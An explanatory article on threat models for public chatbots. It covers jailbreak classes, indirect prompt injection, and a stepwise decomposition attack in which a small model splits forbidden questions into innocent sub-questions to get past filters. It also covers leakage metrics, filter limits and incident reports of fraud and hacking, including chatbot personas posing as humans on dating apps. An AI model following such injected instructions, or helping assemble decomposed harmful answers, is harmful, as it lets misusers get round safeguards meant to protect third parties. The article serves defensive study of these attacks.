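# Threat models for public chatbots with very large numbers of users

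## What a public chatbot is and what a threat model contains

A public chatbot is a general-purpose conversational AI service that anyone can use with little or no identity check. People type messages in ordinary language and the service replies. They might ask it to redraft a letter, solve a homework problem or answer a question about a rash. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. These services' abilities can also help someone defraud pensioners or make a poison, so developers try to withhold some kinds of help, and some people try to get it anyway.

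A threat model is a description of what a system must prevent, who might cause it, what access and budget they would have, and what counts as failure. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. Writing one for a chatbot is awkward, mostly because of how the service works.

### The parts of the service

A public chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of numerical parameters (its weights) that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, explains for non-specialists how developers train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and picks up what that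 text contains about chemistry or network software along with the grammar. In post-training, developers use example answers and automated grading to tune the model towards good responses, and add constraints so that it declines certain kinds of request. The model therefore learns a tendency to refuse, but most of the knowledge it gained in pre-training stays in its weights.

The service puts a system prompt in front of the user's message, with standing instructions about what to answer and what to avoid. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe this as simple concatenation. If the service can search the web, it also fetches pages that match the question and appends them. The model then receives one long string that mixes the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever strangers wrote on those pages. Developers label the parts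 and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but that priority is a learned tendency.

Many services also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that known tricks for getting forbidden answers worked on OpenAI's chatbots but had much less effect on Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard. It concluded that Bing Chat and Bard filtered content with something beyond the model itself, though the researchers could not see the services' internals and offered this as an approximation.

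Accounts let the provider limit how much one person sends, review their earlier requests and block them. The Chinese company Baidu suspended accounts on its chatbot, Ernie, after repeated failed attempts to get round its rules, which was one reason Deng and colleagues left Ernie out of their experiment. But accounts are a weak barrier. ChatGPT has worked without one since April 2024, and signing up takes little more than an email address.

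The last part is tools. Web search was the first tool most people encountered, and newer services do much more. OpenAI's "dots", agents introduced in September 2026, watch a user's email and calendar for changes and browse sites on a remote machine. With permission, they also sign in to the user's accounts and make purchases, though the user confirms each payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). An agent with a password manager can do some harm directly, whereas a chatbot without tools can do harm only through what a person does after reading its words.

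### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, classifiers, monitoring or access limits. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The word comes from software security, where it means removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device or program (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Don't Listen To Me*).

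In a harmless, invented example, a library chatbot is instructed never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who did it, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks for a short scene in which two retired policemen discuss the case over dinner, and the scene names the butler as the culprit. The model already contained the ending, and the request for a scene was different enough from the requests it had learned to decline that the chatbot did not decline this one.

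That trick is a narrow jailbreak if it works only for this book. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the library, it would be a single form of words that gets the ending of nearly every novel. The difference matters a lot to anyone who needs twenty answers, because with a narrow jailbreak they have to start again at each question.

Indirect prompt injection differs in that the user does nothing wrong; the instructions are hidden in a page, file or message that a chatbot reads for the user. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, from April 2023, gives a clear early example. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a line of white text to his online biography, invisible to human readers, asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. A biography that the system later generated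 for him said that he had received several awards but unfortunately none for his work with cows. The model followed both the user's request and the instruction on Narayanan's page because, as described above, they were concatenated into one string.

### Jailbreaking from 2022 to 2025

For its first year or so, jailbreaking was mostly a hobby. MIT Technology Review described people on sites such as Reddit getting ChatGPT to endorse racism or conspiracy theories, or to suggest shoplifting and building explosives. OpenAI added the successful tricks to its training data and used other chatbots to look for more, but new ones kept appearing. The same article called connecting chatbots to the web and email a far bigger problem than jailbreaking. That ranking looks reasonable for early 2023, because a rude or reckless answer embarrassed the company but probably taught the user nothing they couldn't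 have found with a search engine.

Research at the time measured jailbreaks similarly. Deng and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful when the chatbot attempted to answer a question that its usage policy forbade, and said they did not check whether the answer was correct. This measure is sensible if the harm is a screenshot of a chatbot breaking its own rules, but poor if the harm is what a reader does with the answer, because wrong instructions for a dangerous task may not help.

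Yu and colleagues went a step further and had people rate how detailed the harmful answers were. They collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and similar sources and sorted them into five classes:

- disguising the intent
- role play
- dictating the form of the answer
- having the model simulate some other AI
- mixtures of these

They then asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write their own, and found that participants often succeeded whatever their expertise. An automated assistant that kept rewording failed prompts got 729 out of 766 to work. These were chatbots of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so neither result shows how often an amateur succeeds today. But the task probably still depends on skill with language, which is much more common than skill with software.

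Jailbreaks became serious because the models behind the safeguards improved. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it said it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help a person with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar step over biology with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies presented these steps as precautions, and neither claimed to have shown that its model could take a novice all the way to a weapon. Still, once a developer believes that an answer might help a poisoner, it has to consider the elements of a threat model, which include who is asking, how many tries they get and whether the answer is any good.

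### The parts of a threat model

A complete threat model specifies what the defender is protecting; the attacker's aim, knowledge, access and budget; and how the defender tests whether the defence worked. Changing any one of these can change whether the same system counts as secure.

Yu and colleagues wrote out a threat model for their experiments. The target is a text-based commercial model that nobody has tampered with in training. The attacker wants output that the developer meant to withhold, has only the public interface with no special privileges, and doesn't know the weights or the details of the defences. They used OpenAI's usage policy to judge whether output was harmful, since there was no universal standard. Their threat model doesn't limit the attacker's attempts, hours or money. That's fine for finding out whether jailbreaks are possible, but a developer deciding whether a safeguard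 is good enough needs to specify those limits, because most safeguards will probably fail against someone with unlimited attempts.

A bank's website makes a useful comparison, since security engineers have had decades to think about it.

| Part | Bank website | Public chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thing to protect | Customers' money and records | People whom someone could hurt with the chatbot's help; the user's own data and accounts, once tools connect to them |
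| Attacker's aim | Move money or copy records belonging to someone else | Get an answer or an action that the developer means to withhold |
| Knowledge | The public site, common software flaws, perhaps stolen passwords | The public service and jailbreaks shared on forums; usually not the weights or the classifiers' settings |
| Access | A login page, and nothing behind it without credentials | The same text box as everyone else, sometimes without an account |
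| Budget | Anything from a lone thief to an organised gang | Anything from an idle hour to a funded group with many accounts |
| Test of success | No transaction without the account holder's authority | Disputed |

Someone attacking a public chatbot is an ordinary user from the first message. The attack consists of sending messages, as every user does, so there is no break-in to detect. Most of a bank's defences are meant to keep out attackers, who usually start outside. But banks face a similar problem with customers who launder money through their own accounts. Better locks don't stop these customers, so banks check identities and monitor transactions. A chatbot provider can monitor use too, but it often has no verified identity to attach to the record.

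A chatbot's input is also harder to restrict than a bank's. A transfer form takes an amount and an account number, and the bank's software can reject everything else. One classic attack on websites is to type database commands into a form field, which engineers can reliably prevent by passing whatever the visitor typed to the database strictly as data. No equally reliable defense exists for a chatbot, whose purpose is to act on what free text means. The text can also be in almost any language. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English make up over half of active users, so a safeguard that works well only in English leaves most of the service uncovered.

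The hardest difference, to my mind's eye of any engineer used to banks, is that the model cannot verify who is asking.

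## Defining a breach when the system withholds information

Chatbot providers have no agreed test for a breach, whereas a bank can ask whether the account holder authorized a payment. Confidentiality, the part of security that governs who may read what, is a poor basis for such a test, even though it is the obvious place to look for one.

A hospital keeps each patient's file in one system, lists the staff who may open it and logs every opening. If someone off the list reads the file, that is a breach, and the log is proof of it. A chatbot has no such file, because its knowledge of chemistry is mixed in the model's weights with everything else, and nobody can attach a permission to the dangerous part. The same facts about solvents can be useful to both a pharmacist and a poisoner. There is also no list of permitted readers, since anyone may use the service, and textbooks already print a good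 deal of what the developer wants the chatbot to withhold.

Exact wording also matters less. To prevent leaks, companies run software that searches outgoing email for particular strings, such as card numbers. This works because a card number with two wrong digits is useless. But instructions still work when reworded, so a Portuguese paraphrase does as much harm as the English original.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) points to a precedent in data privacy. Organisations that released records about individuals first tried deleting the names, but researchers identified people anyway by combining the remaining details with information from elsewhere. The eventual answer was differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a release can reveal about any one person. It shifted attention from what was released to what a reader could work out from it, and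 a chatbot provider can make the same shift.

### Four definitions

The simplest definition is that a breach occurs when the model produces a forbidden output. In the formal version by Glukhov and colleagues, each request has a set of forbidden replies. An attacker, whom they call a security adversary, scores 1 if the model's reply is in that set and 0 otherwise, and the service is secure only if no request ever scores 1. The definition is popular because a breach can be judged from a single reply, and a classifier can do this while the user waits.

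Automated judges use different criteria for a successful jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on the same human-labelled replies. One judge checks whether the reply is an instance of a named harmful behaviour, another scores how specific and convincing it is, and another looks for a sufficiently complete answer. On the harder of the two datasets, which leaves out plain refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark had a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of the replies it counted as successful jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels.

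Under a policy definition, a breach occurs when the service does something that its provider's rules forbid. This overlaps with a definition based on forbidden output, but rules can also cover the user's purpose. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a threat report on people who used language models at each step of fraudulent job applications. A cover letter is harmless text, but the applicant's purpose makes it a breach. The output doesn't have to be useful, so a model that answers with nonsense when the rules require a refusal has also broken them. The definition is therefore useful to a developer checking whether its refusal training worked, but much less useful for comparing companies, because each writes its own rules and can change them at any time.

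A third possible definition is that a breach occurs when the user learns something impermissible, whether from one reply or several. Under this definition, no single reply has to be bad, but the provider needs some idea of what the user knew beforehand.

Under the last definition, which is based on capability, a breach occurs when the user becomes able to do something harmful that they otherwise could not. The model's uplift is the difference it makes compared with a baseline, the tools the person could have used instead. A user can gain capability without learning anything, as when a chatbot writes a working program for someone who can't read code. This definition is the closest to the harm people fear, but it is the hardest to apply because the provider has a record of the messages and usually doesn't know what happened afterwards.

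The definitions come apart on quite ordinary cases, all of them invented here:

| Case | Forbidden output | Policy broken | Impermissible learning | New capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot playing a villain gives detailed instructions for a poison, and they are wrong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Six harmless answers let someone work out which of four chemicals is the dangerous one | No | Only if the rules cover purpose | Yes | Only if they could not have found out elsewhere |
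| The chatbot repeats a library book's account of how a wartime bomb worked | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes, if the reader did not know it | Probably not |
| A fraudster who cannot program gets a bulk-mailing tool without saying what it is for | No | Yes | No | Yes, if no other tool would do |

A forbidden-output test takes little enough compute to run on every message, so providers will keep using it as an alarm. But it does not flag the cases in the second and fourth rows, and it flags the one in the first row, where the poisoner has gained nothing.

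### The inferential adversary

Glukhov and colleagues set out to measure the case in the second row. They define an inferential adversary as someone who wants to learn more about a forbidden matter from the model's replies, and who succeeds to the extent that their beliefs change. This adversary doesn't need a jailbreak and can instead use decomposition, which means getting forbidden help by asking many harmless-looking questions and combining the answers.

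The researchers automated this with a small model under the attacker's control and a larger, safeguarded model as the target. In general terms it goes like this:

1. The attacker gives the small model the forbidden question.
2. The small model writes a few sub-questions, each of which makes sense alone and looks innocent.
3. It sends them to the target, past whatever filters the provider runs on requests and replies.
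4. It pulls the relevant fact out of each reply and adds it to a set of notes.
5. It writes another round of sub-questions in the light of the notes.
6. After the last round, it answers the original question from the notes.

Some jailbreaks also break a request into pieces, for example by splitting up a forbidden word so that a filter won't recognise it. In those attacks the target still produces a forbidden reply, which an output filter might block. With decomposition, the attacker assembles the forbidden answer on their own computer, where the target's output filter can't block it.

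To put a number on the attacker's gain, the researchers used multiple-choice questions, where beliefs are just probabilities over the options. They compared the attacker's probability for the correct answer before the exchange with the probability after it, and defined impermissible information leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \times \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

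With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 10% to 90% the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, because both multiply the probability by nine, but only the first leaves the attacker knowing anything. Multiplying the logarithm by the final probability gives a leakage of 2.85 bits for the first rise and 0.03 for the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden question has four candidate answers and the attacker has no idea which is right, so each starts at 25%. The attacker asks some harmless questions, and the replies raise the probability of the right answer to 70% and lower the others to 10% each. The right answer's probability has grown 2.8 times, which is 1.49 bits, and weighting that by the final 70% gives a leakage of 1.04 bits. The attacker's uncertainty, measured as entropy, has fallen from 2 bits to 1.36. Entropy is roughly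 the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer. The defence still gets a perfect score on a forbidden-output test, because no reply broke a rule.

The fall in uncertainty is the wrong measure because it ignores whether the attacker has moved towards the right answer. If the same replies had raised a wrong answer to 70% and left the right one at 10%, uncertainty would have fallen by exactly as much, but leakage would be about −0.13 bits. The attacker would be confident but mistaken, which a provider can accept. For this reason, Glukhov and colleagues chose their lopsided measure over mutual information, the standard one.

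The experiment used biology and chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. It included only the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta, flagged as unsafe. The target was a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. Llama Guard checked its inputs and outputs, and another classifier looked for jailbreaks. The attackers were two much smaller models, each of which asked two rounds of three sub-questions. The experiment compared them with PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model keeps rewording a forbidden request until the target model answers it.

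| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more information in every pairing and set off the filters less often. Three of the four differences were statistically significant, but the gap for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance (p = 0.317). The researchers suspect that decomposition gains a little information from each reply, whereas PAIR has to find one message that both gets past the filter and states the forbidden question plainly enough to get it answered.

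If those figures are in bits, the largest is slightly smaller than the leak from six questions in the worked example. I wouldn't call that proof of danger, partly because of the questions used. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP without refusing, so some of what counts here as leakage is probably information that another developer's models give out freely. A small model's improved quiz score is also weak evidence that a person would be more likely to succeed in a laboratory. But the experiment does show that a filter can work as intended on nearly every message while the attacker's beliefs still change substantially.

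### Limiting what a user can learn

If the danger lies in the total that someone learns, the defence should limit that total. Glukhov and colleagues call this information censorship. The provider picks a maximum expected leakage, ε, and a number of questions, k. A defence qualifies if expected leakage stays at or below ε for every attacker in a specified class, whichever k questions they ask.

Nobody can check every possible combination of questions, but there is a proven limit on the total leakage. If each reply on its own leaks at most ε, k replies leak at most k times ε, plus a term for how far the replies depend on one another. In simple cases that term is zero.

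They also described a mechanism that meets the limit by adapting randomised response, a survey technique that protects people who answer sensitive questions. The service returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. To set t, the provider divides ε by the worst leak that any single reply could cause. If the result is above 1, t is set to 1 and every reply goes through.

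Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worst single reply would leak 0.5 bits and the provider will accept 0.05. Then t is 0.1, and nine replies in ten come back blank. Everyone gets the blanks, because the mechanism can't tell honest users from dishonest ones. If blanks are worthless to honest users, the theorem implies that the expected usefulness of the service falls to exactly t times what it was, in this case a tenth. An attacker with twenty questions could still collect up to one bit, nearly as much as in the worked example, so the poisoner is still at about 70%.

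A cleverer mechanism than random blanks might do better, but a proven bound limits every defence that meets the ceiling. An honest user can gain no more information than the sum of ε, whatever they want to know that the answer to the attacker's question wouldn't already tell them, and whatever pushes the attacker towards harmless conclusions. For someone who wants a cake recipe, the second quantity is large and the bound hardly limits them. For a toxicologist whose question is nearly the same as the poisoner's, it is close to zero, so the toxicologist can learn little more than the poisoner is allowed to.

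I don't think anyone could build this as stated, because the provider would need a list of every malicious question, the right answers, the attackers' starting beliefs and the worst leak from any possible reply. But the trade-off doesn't depend on having these. Real providers who worry about decomposition review a user's past requests together, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers what happens when the attacker spreads the pieces over accounts that the provider can't connect. Its set of harmful tasks required 365 distinct pieces of functionality, and the study gathered 11,393 harmless requests for those same pieces. If honest requests also come from new accounts that look just like the attacker's, the provider has to treat the two alike, so any tightening of the safeguards blocks more harmless requests (false positives).

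### How far a filter can judge by meaning

Some of the same researchers had argued a year earlier, in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), that no filter can always recognise dangerous meaning when the words disguise it. They gave separate arguments about programs, codes and combinations.

The argument about programs rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. Some programs are malware and others are not, so no filter can correctly classify every program that a model might write or receive.

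The library chatbot from earlier illustrates the argument about codes, which concerns ordinary text. The chatbot must never reveal who did it. A reader asks it to reply "sunny" if the butler is guilty and "cloudy" if he isn't, and it replies "sunny". A filter that checks only replies would treat this as a remark about the weather. In general, for any reply the filter allows and any reply it forbids, some code turns the forbidden one into the allowed one, and the user may know that code. If a coded version of a forbidden text is as bad as the text itself, which seems right when the reader can decode it, the filter must forbid the allowed reply too. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed reply, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

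That conclusion is much weaker in practice than it sounds. A filter that reads the request along with the reply will find the instruction about sunny and cloudy, and the researchers concede that their strict result about outputs doesn't apply to such a filter. They add that reading requests runs into the problem about programs. But Rice's theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, and they concede that it does not technically apply to real ones. Antivirus software has the same theoretical limit, and people still use it. A provider can also refuse to send replies that its filter can't interpret, which would annoy a few people who like ciphers but probably make little difference to everyone else.

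The argument also assumes that the model can follow the instructions for a code accurately. This was doubtful in 2023 for models without extra tools, but it is less doubtful now. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

A better model could do the filtering, but the filter would then need about as much compute as the chatbot. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. The proof hides a harmful request inside a cryptographic time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a fixed, moderately long computation to open. The model has time to open it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't, so it can't distinguish the puzzle from an innocent message. The proof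 shows that such prompts exist for some possible model, given a standard kind of cryptographic assumption. It doesn't show that today's chatbots solve such puzzles on request, and it doesn't rule out checking the reply afterwards.

The argument about combinations holds up best. It describes decomposition, which the 2023 paper called "mosaic prompts". The paper's example is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until they pay. Each function in it can be benign, and a user can request each in a separate conversation. Judging individual messages more accurately doesn't help, because each one is harmless.

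Decomposition is limited by the attacker's knowledge of which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with the alphabet. A chatbot that will print single letters will, in a sense, print any forbidden document, but only for someone who already knows the order of the letters. Decomposition is therefore most useful to people who understand the overall shape of a task but lack some parts of it. It is less useful to a complete novice, unless the model also supplies the plan.

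### When the information is public anyway

A common objection is that withholding an answer a search engine would have given protects nobody and insults the honest users who asked.

Much of the information that chatbots withhold seems to be available elsewhere. Brown and colleagues found that most of the tasks in existing safety tests could be solved with web searches or by questioning open-weight models with few or no safeguards. (Open-weight models have published parameters, so anyone can run or alter them.) Their paper opens with the man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, an attack that left one dead and seven injured. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They use the case to show, correctly, that real misuse arrives in innocent-looking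 pieces. But it is a fairly weak example of uplift, because anyone can look up Arizona's fireworks laws with a search engine.

Even when the facts are already public, a chatbot supplies more than facts. Someone baking sourdough for the first time can find thousands of recipes, but can't so easily find a person who will pick one that suits their flour, notice that they have misread the salt, and work out from a description why the loaf collapsed. A chatbot offers this help at any hour, and no web page contains it because it depends on the particular baker's mistakes. The same help would be very useful to someone trying to make something dangerous.

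Whether it matters for a given task is an empirical question, and Brown and colleagues tried to answer it with a definition of misuse uplift:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

One measure of a breach takes the share of a set of harmful tasks, T, that an attacker completes with a strong, safeguarded model and subtracts the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when simply asked. Public facts that the weak model can already provide therefore cancel out. The leakage measure doesn't subtract this baseline, so it counts information the attacker could have looked up elsewhere as gained from the chatbot.

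To find tasks where the difference might be large, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones. They kept the questions that three capable models answered the same way, that Claude models refused, and that weak models mostly got wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 1,227 reached the refusal stage. After the test against weak models, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained.

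On those 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Decomposition raised it to 45.3%, and to 50.6% when the researchers had trained the small model to write better sub-questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% correctly with no attack, so there was less need to break questions up, and jailbreaks did better (88.7%) than decomposition (82.0%).

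On some questions, a strong model adds a lot even when its safeguards hold against direct requests. Such questions may be fairly rare. The test against weak models removed the great majority of the refused questions, which suggests that weak models can often answer questions that stronger ones refuse. The experiment was also biased toward making the strong model look useful, because the researchers selected questions that weak models fail. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it.

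*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) split each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral questions, put them to pairs of chatbots, and had four AI judges pick the recombined answer that would give more practical help. This comes nearer to measuring capability than multiple choice does, but it ranks chatbots only against each other, so a chatbot that won every comparison could still be no more helpful than a library.

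### How good jailbroken answers are

Research on jailbreaks also confuses looking helpful with being helpful, which mostly makes jailbreaks look more successful than they are. According to Mu, early studies often counted a reply as a success if it did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sorted replies into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and real successes. Checking by hand, they found that a widely used method with GPT-4 as judge overstated attack success by 27% on average. In one case, the judge counted a reply about online assault as a success, although the request was about physical assault.

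*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated judging methods on 154 replies in which models chose to give a convincing false answer instead of refusing. These replies should not count as successful jailbreaks, but the methods labelled between 57.1% and 95.5% of them as successes. The paper's own method splits a reply into steps, checks each by web search and then checks whether the order works. Checking the steps and their order matters because about 95% of the multi-step requests in the study were for procedures. On three of four public benchmarks, the method rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of sampled replies that had previously been counted as successes.

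Their method still passed 42.2% of the false replies, though nobody had verified that all of those replies were false. It also counts a step as correct only if a web source supports it, so it is best at confirming what is already public. It would probably mark down a correct step that no source contained, and answers with such steps are the most worrying.

Bomb recipes are hard to grade, so *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests jailbreaks on questions that are easy to grade. The researchers instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses. PAIR, the rewording attack from the decomposition experiment, reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with many examples of a compliant assistant reduced it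 very little. To test Claude 3.5 Haiku's real safety training, the researchers rewrote school arithmetic to be about bombs and drug smuggling. Jailbreaks got past the refusals and lowered accuracy by up to 26%. In one illustration, a jailbroken model worked out a trafficker's pay in confident detail and got 7 kilograms when the right answer was 20.

Jailbreaks can make a model less accurate, which might reassure a provider, but studies disagree on whether more capable models lose as much accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much as smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, found smaller losses in the more capable of their company's newer models. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Anthropic was studying its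 own products, but the result is unwelcome for the company, which makes it easier to believe.

The two findings are probably compatible. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models of different sizes, and the attacks that reduced performance most rewrote the question, so some of the loss may have come from garbling it. Most of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study were ciphers, which leave the question intact for any model able to decode it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The strongest jailbreak they tested, an automated search for text that gets a request past the classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks reducing the quality of answers when arguing that a model is safe.

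Jailbreaks still reduce performance somewhat on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, they reduced it by 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that was mostly recall. In a preliminary test on a task that required the model to act over many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Troubleshooting somebody's failed experiment is presumably closer to these harder tasks than to a quiz, but none of these studies measured the loss when a model was helping a real person.

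## Listing the people who misuse a chatbot on purpose

The harm a chatbot's answer can do depends on who receives it, so a threat model needs a list of the people who might be asking. If a jailbroken model makes a mistake about chemistry, it might ruin the plans of someone who knows no chemistry, while a chemist would spot the mistake and carry on.

Usage policies sort misuse by subject, which puts a student who is curious about ransomware in the same category as a gang that sells it. Defenders benefit more from grouping people by how they would react to the same obstacle. That reaction depends on what people want, what they already know, how long they will keep trying, how much they can spend and how much they would mind being identified.

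| Class | Aim | Skill | Patience | Money | Fear of being identified | What the chatbot adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The curious | See whether it will answer | Ordinary | Minutes | None | Slight | Amusement |
| Jailbreak hobbyists | Beat the safeguards, often for an audience | High with prompts, usually low in weapons | Weeks | Little | Slight; many want credit for their work | The puzzle itself |
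| Novices with harmful intent | Cause a harm they don't know how to cause | Low | Varies a lot | Little | High, if they think of it | Explanation, a plan, help when something fails |
| Fraudsters and other criminals | Money | Mixed | As long as it pays | Some, often other people's | High, so they hide behind stolen or false accounts | Cheap labour |
| Violent individuals and groups | Kill or frighten people | Low for most individuals, higher in groups | Days to years | From nothing to paid subscriptions | None for someone who expects to die | Planning, and advice on weapons |
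| State-backed teams | Intelligence, propaganda, weapons, control of dissidents | Often high | Years | Plenty | Mostly of exposing the state, since arrest is unlikely | Speed, languages, staff they would otherwise hire |

The entries are rough judgements, and some people fit two rows. A novice with harmful intent and a violent individual differ mostly in what they lack. Someone who already has a gun may ask a chatbot only about times and places, so its caution about chemistry would not affect them.

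Hobbyists do little harm themselves, but people in the other classes can reuse what they publish. Pliny the Liberator, one of the best-known hobbyists, claims to have broken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and published its system prompt of about 120,000 characters. Anthropic disputed this, according to the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) partly blame the developers for such public disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that concern weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements with no end date, and many hobbyists prefer to post on X.

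In a table of people who misuse a chatbot, skill is the column most likely to go out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from the preceding eight months. The company concluded that sophistication no longer shows who is behind a hacking operation, because spies, gangs and lone activists now run similar campaigns with AI agents. It is probably better to sort people by patience and fear of being identified, since a more capable model changes these much less.

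### Judging a person over time

A single prompt shows only a small part of what its author is doing. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for supplier lists, tender documents and emails requesting quotations, all of which clerks write every day. Together, the requests were part of a scheme to route European goods through China and Hong Kong to Russian customers, probably including the defence industry. The manager also had Claude write briefings that described the scheme to a director as a way round trade controls. A reviewer would have seen nothing wrong in one email but would have found the purpose stated in the full history.

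Scoring a defence by prompt rather than by person can also make it look successful when it failed. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian operator's openly malicious requests. But the operator also broke the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions, where the safeguards performed less consistently. The operator still obtained a program that recorded a victim's keystrokes and took screenshots.

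An account does not always correspond to one person. That operator's accounts were spread over 16 separate organisations on the service. Conversely, one account that drafted a grant application for virus research turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A French-speaking activist ran a month of attacks using other people's API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model and charge the company for it. The activist's requests were mixed with the rightful owners' traffic, so a key's history could have misled a reviewer about both the activist and the owners.

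Misusers also come back after being banned. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and the operator regained access within days. A threat model that treats each ban as final will undercount the attempts one person can make.

### Fraud and routine hacking

Fraudsters often don't need a jailbreak because most of what they want is ordinary writing. In April 2026, a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps where roughly three in four profiles were Claude posing as a human. Over two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who bought in-app coins to keep messaging. The studio paid real people to handle video calls. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of any companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments could be seen inside a conversation.

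OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams, and Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes fake legal services among the other cases, all built on long-standing tactics. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts tied to scams in the Cambodian town of Poipet, where criminals used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The chatbot lets a small staff use much the same old tactics on more people.

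Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cybersecurity rules in its usage policy. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware and similar tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Some of these people seem to have had little training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The French-speaking activist, working alone in the spring of 2026, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. One intrusion yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

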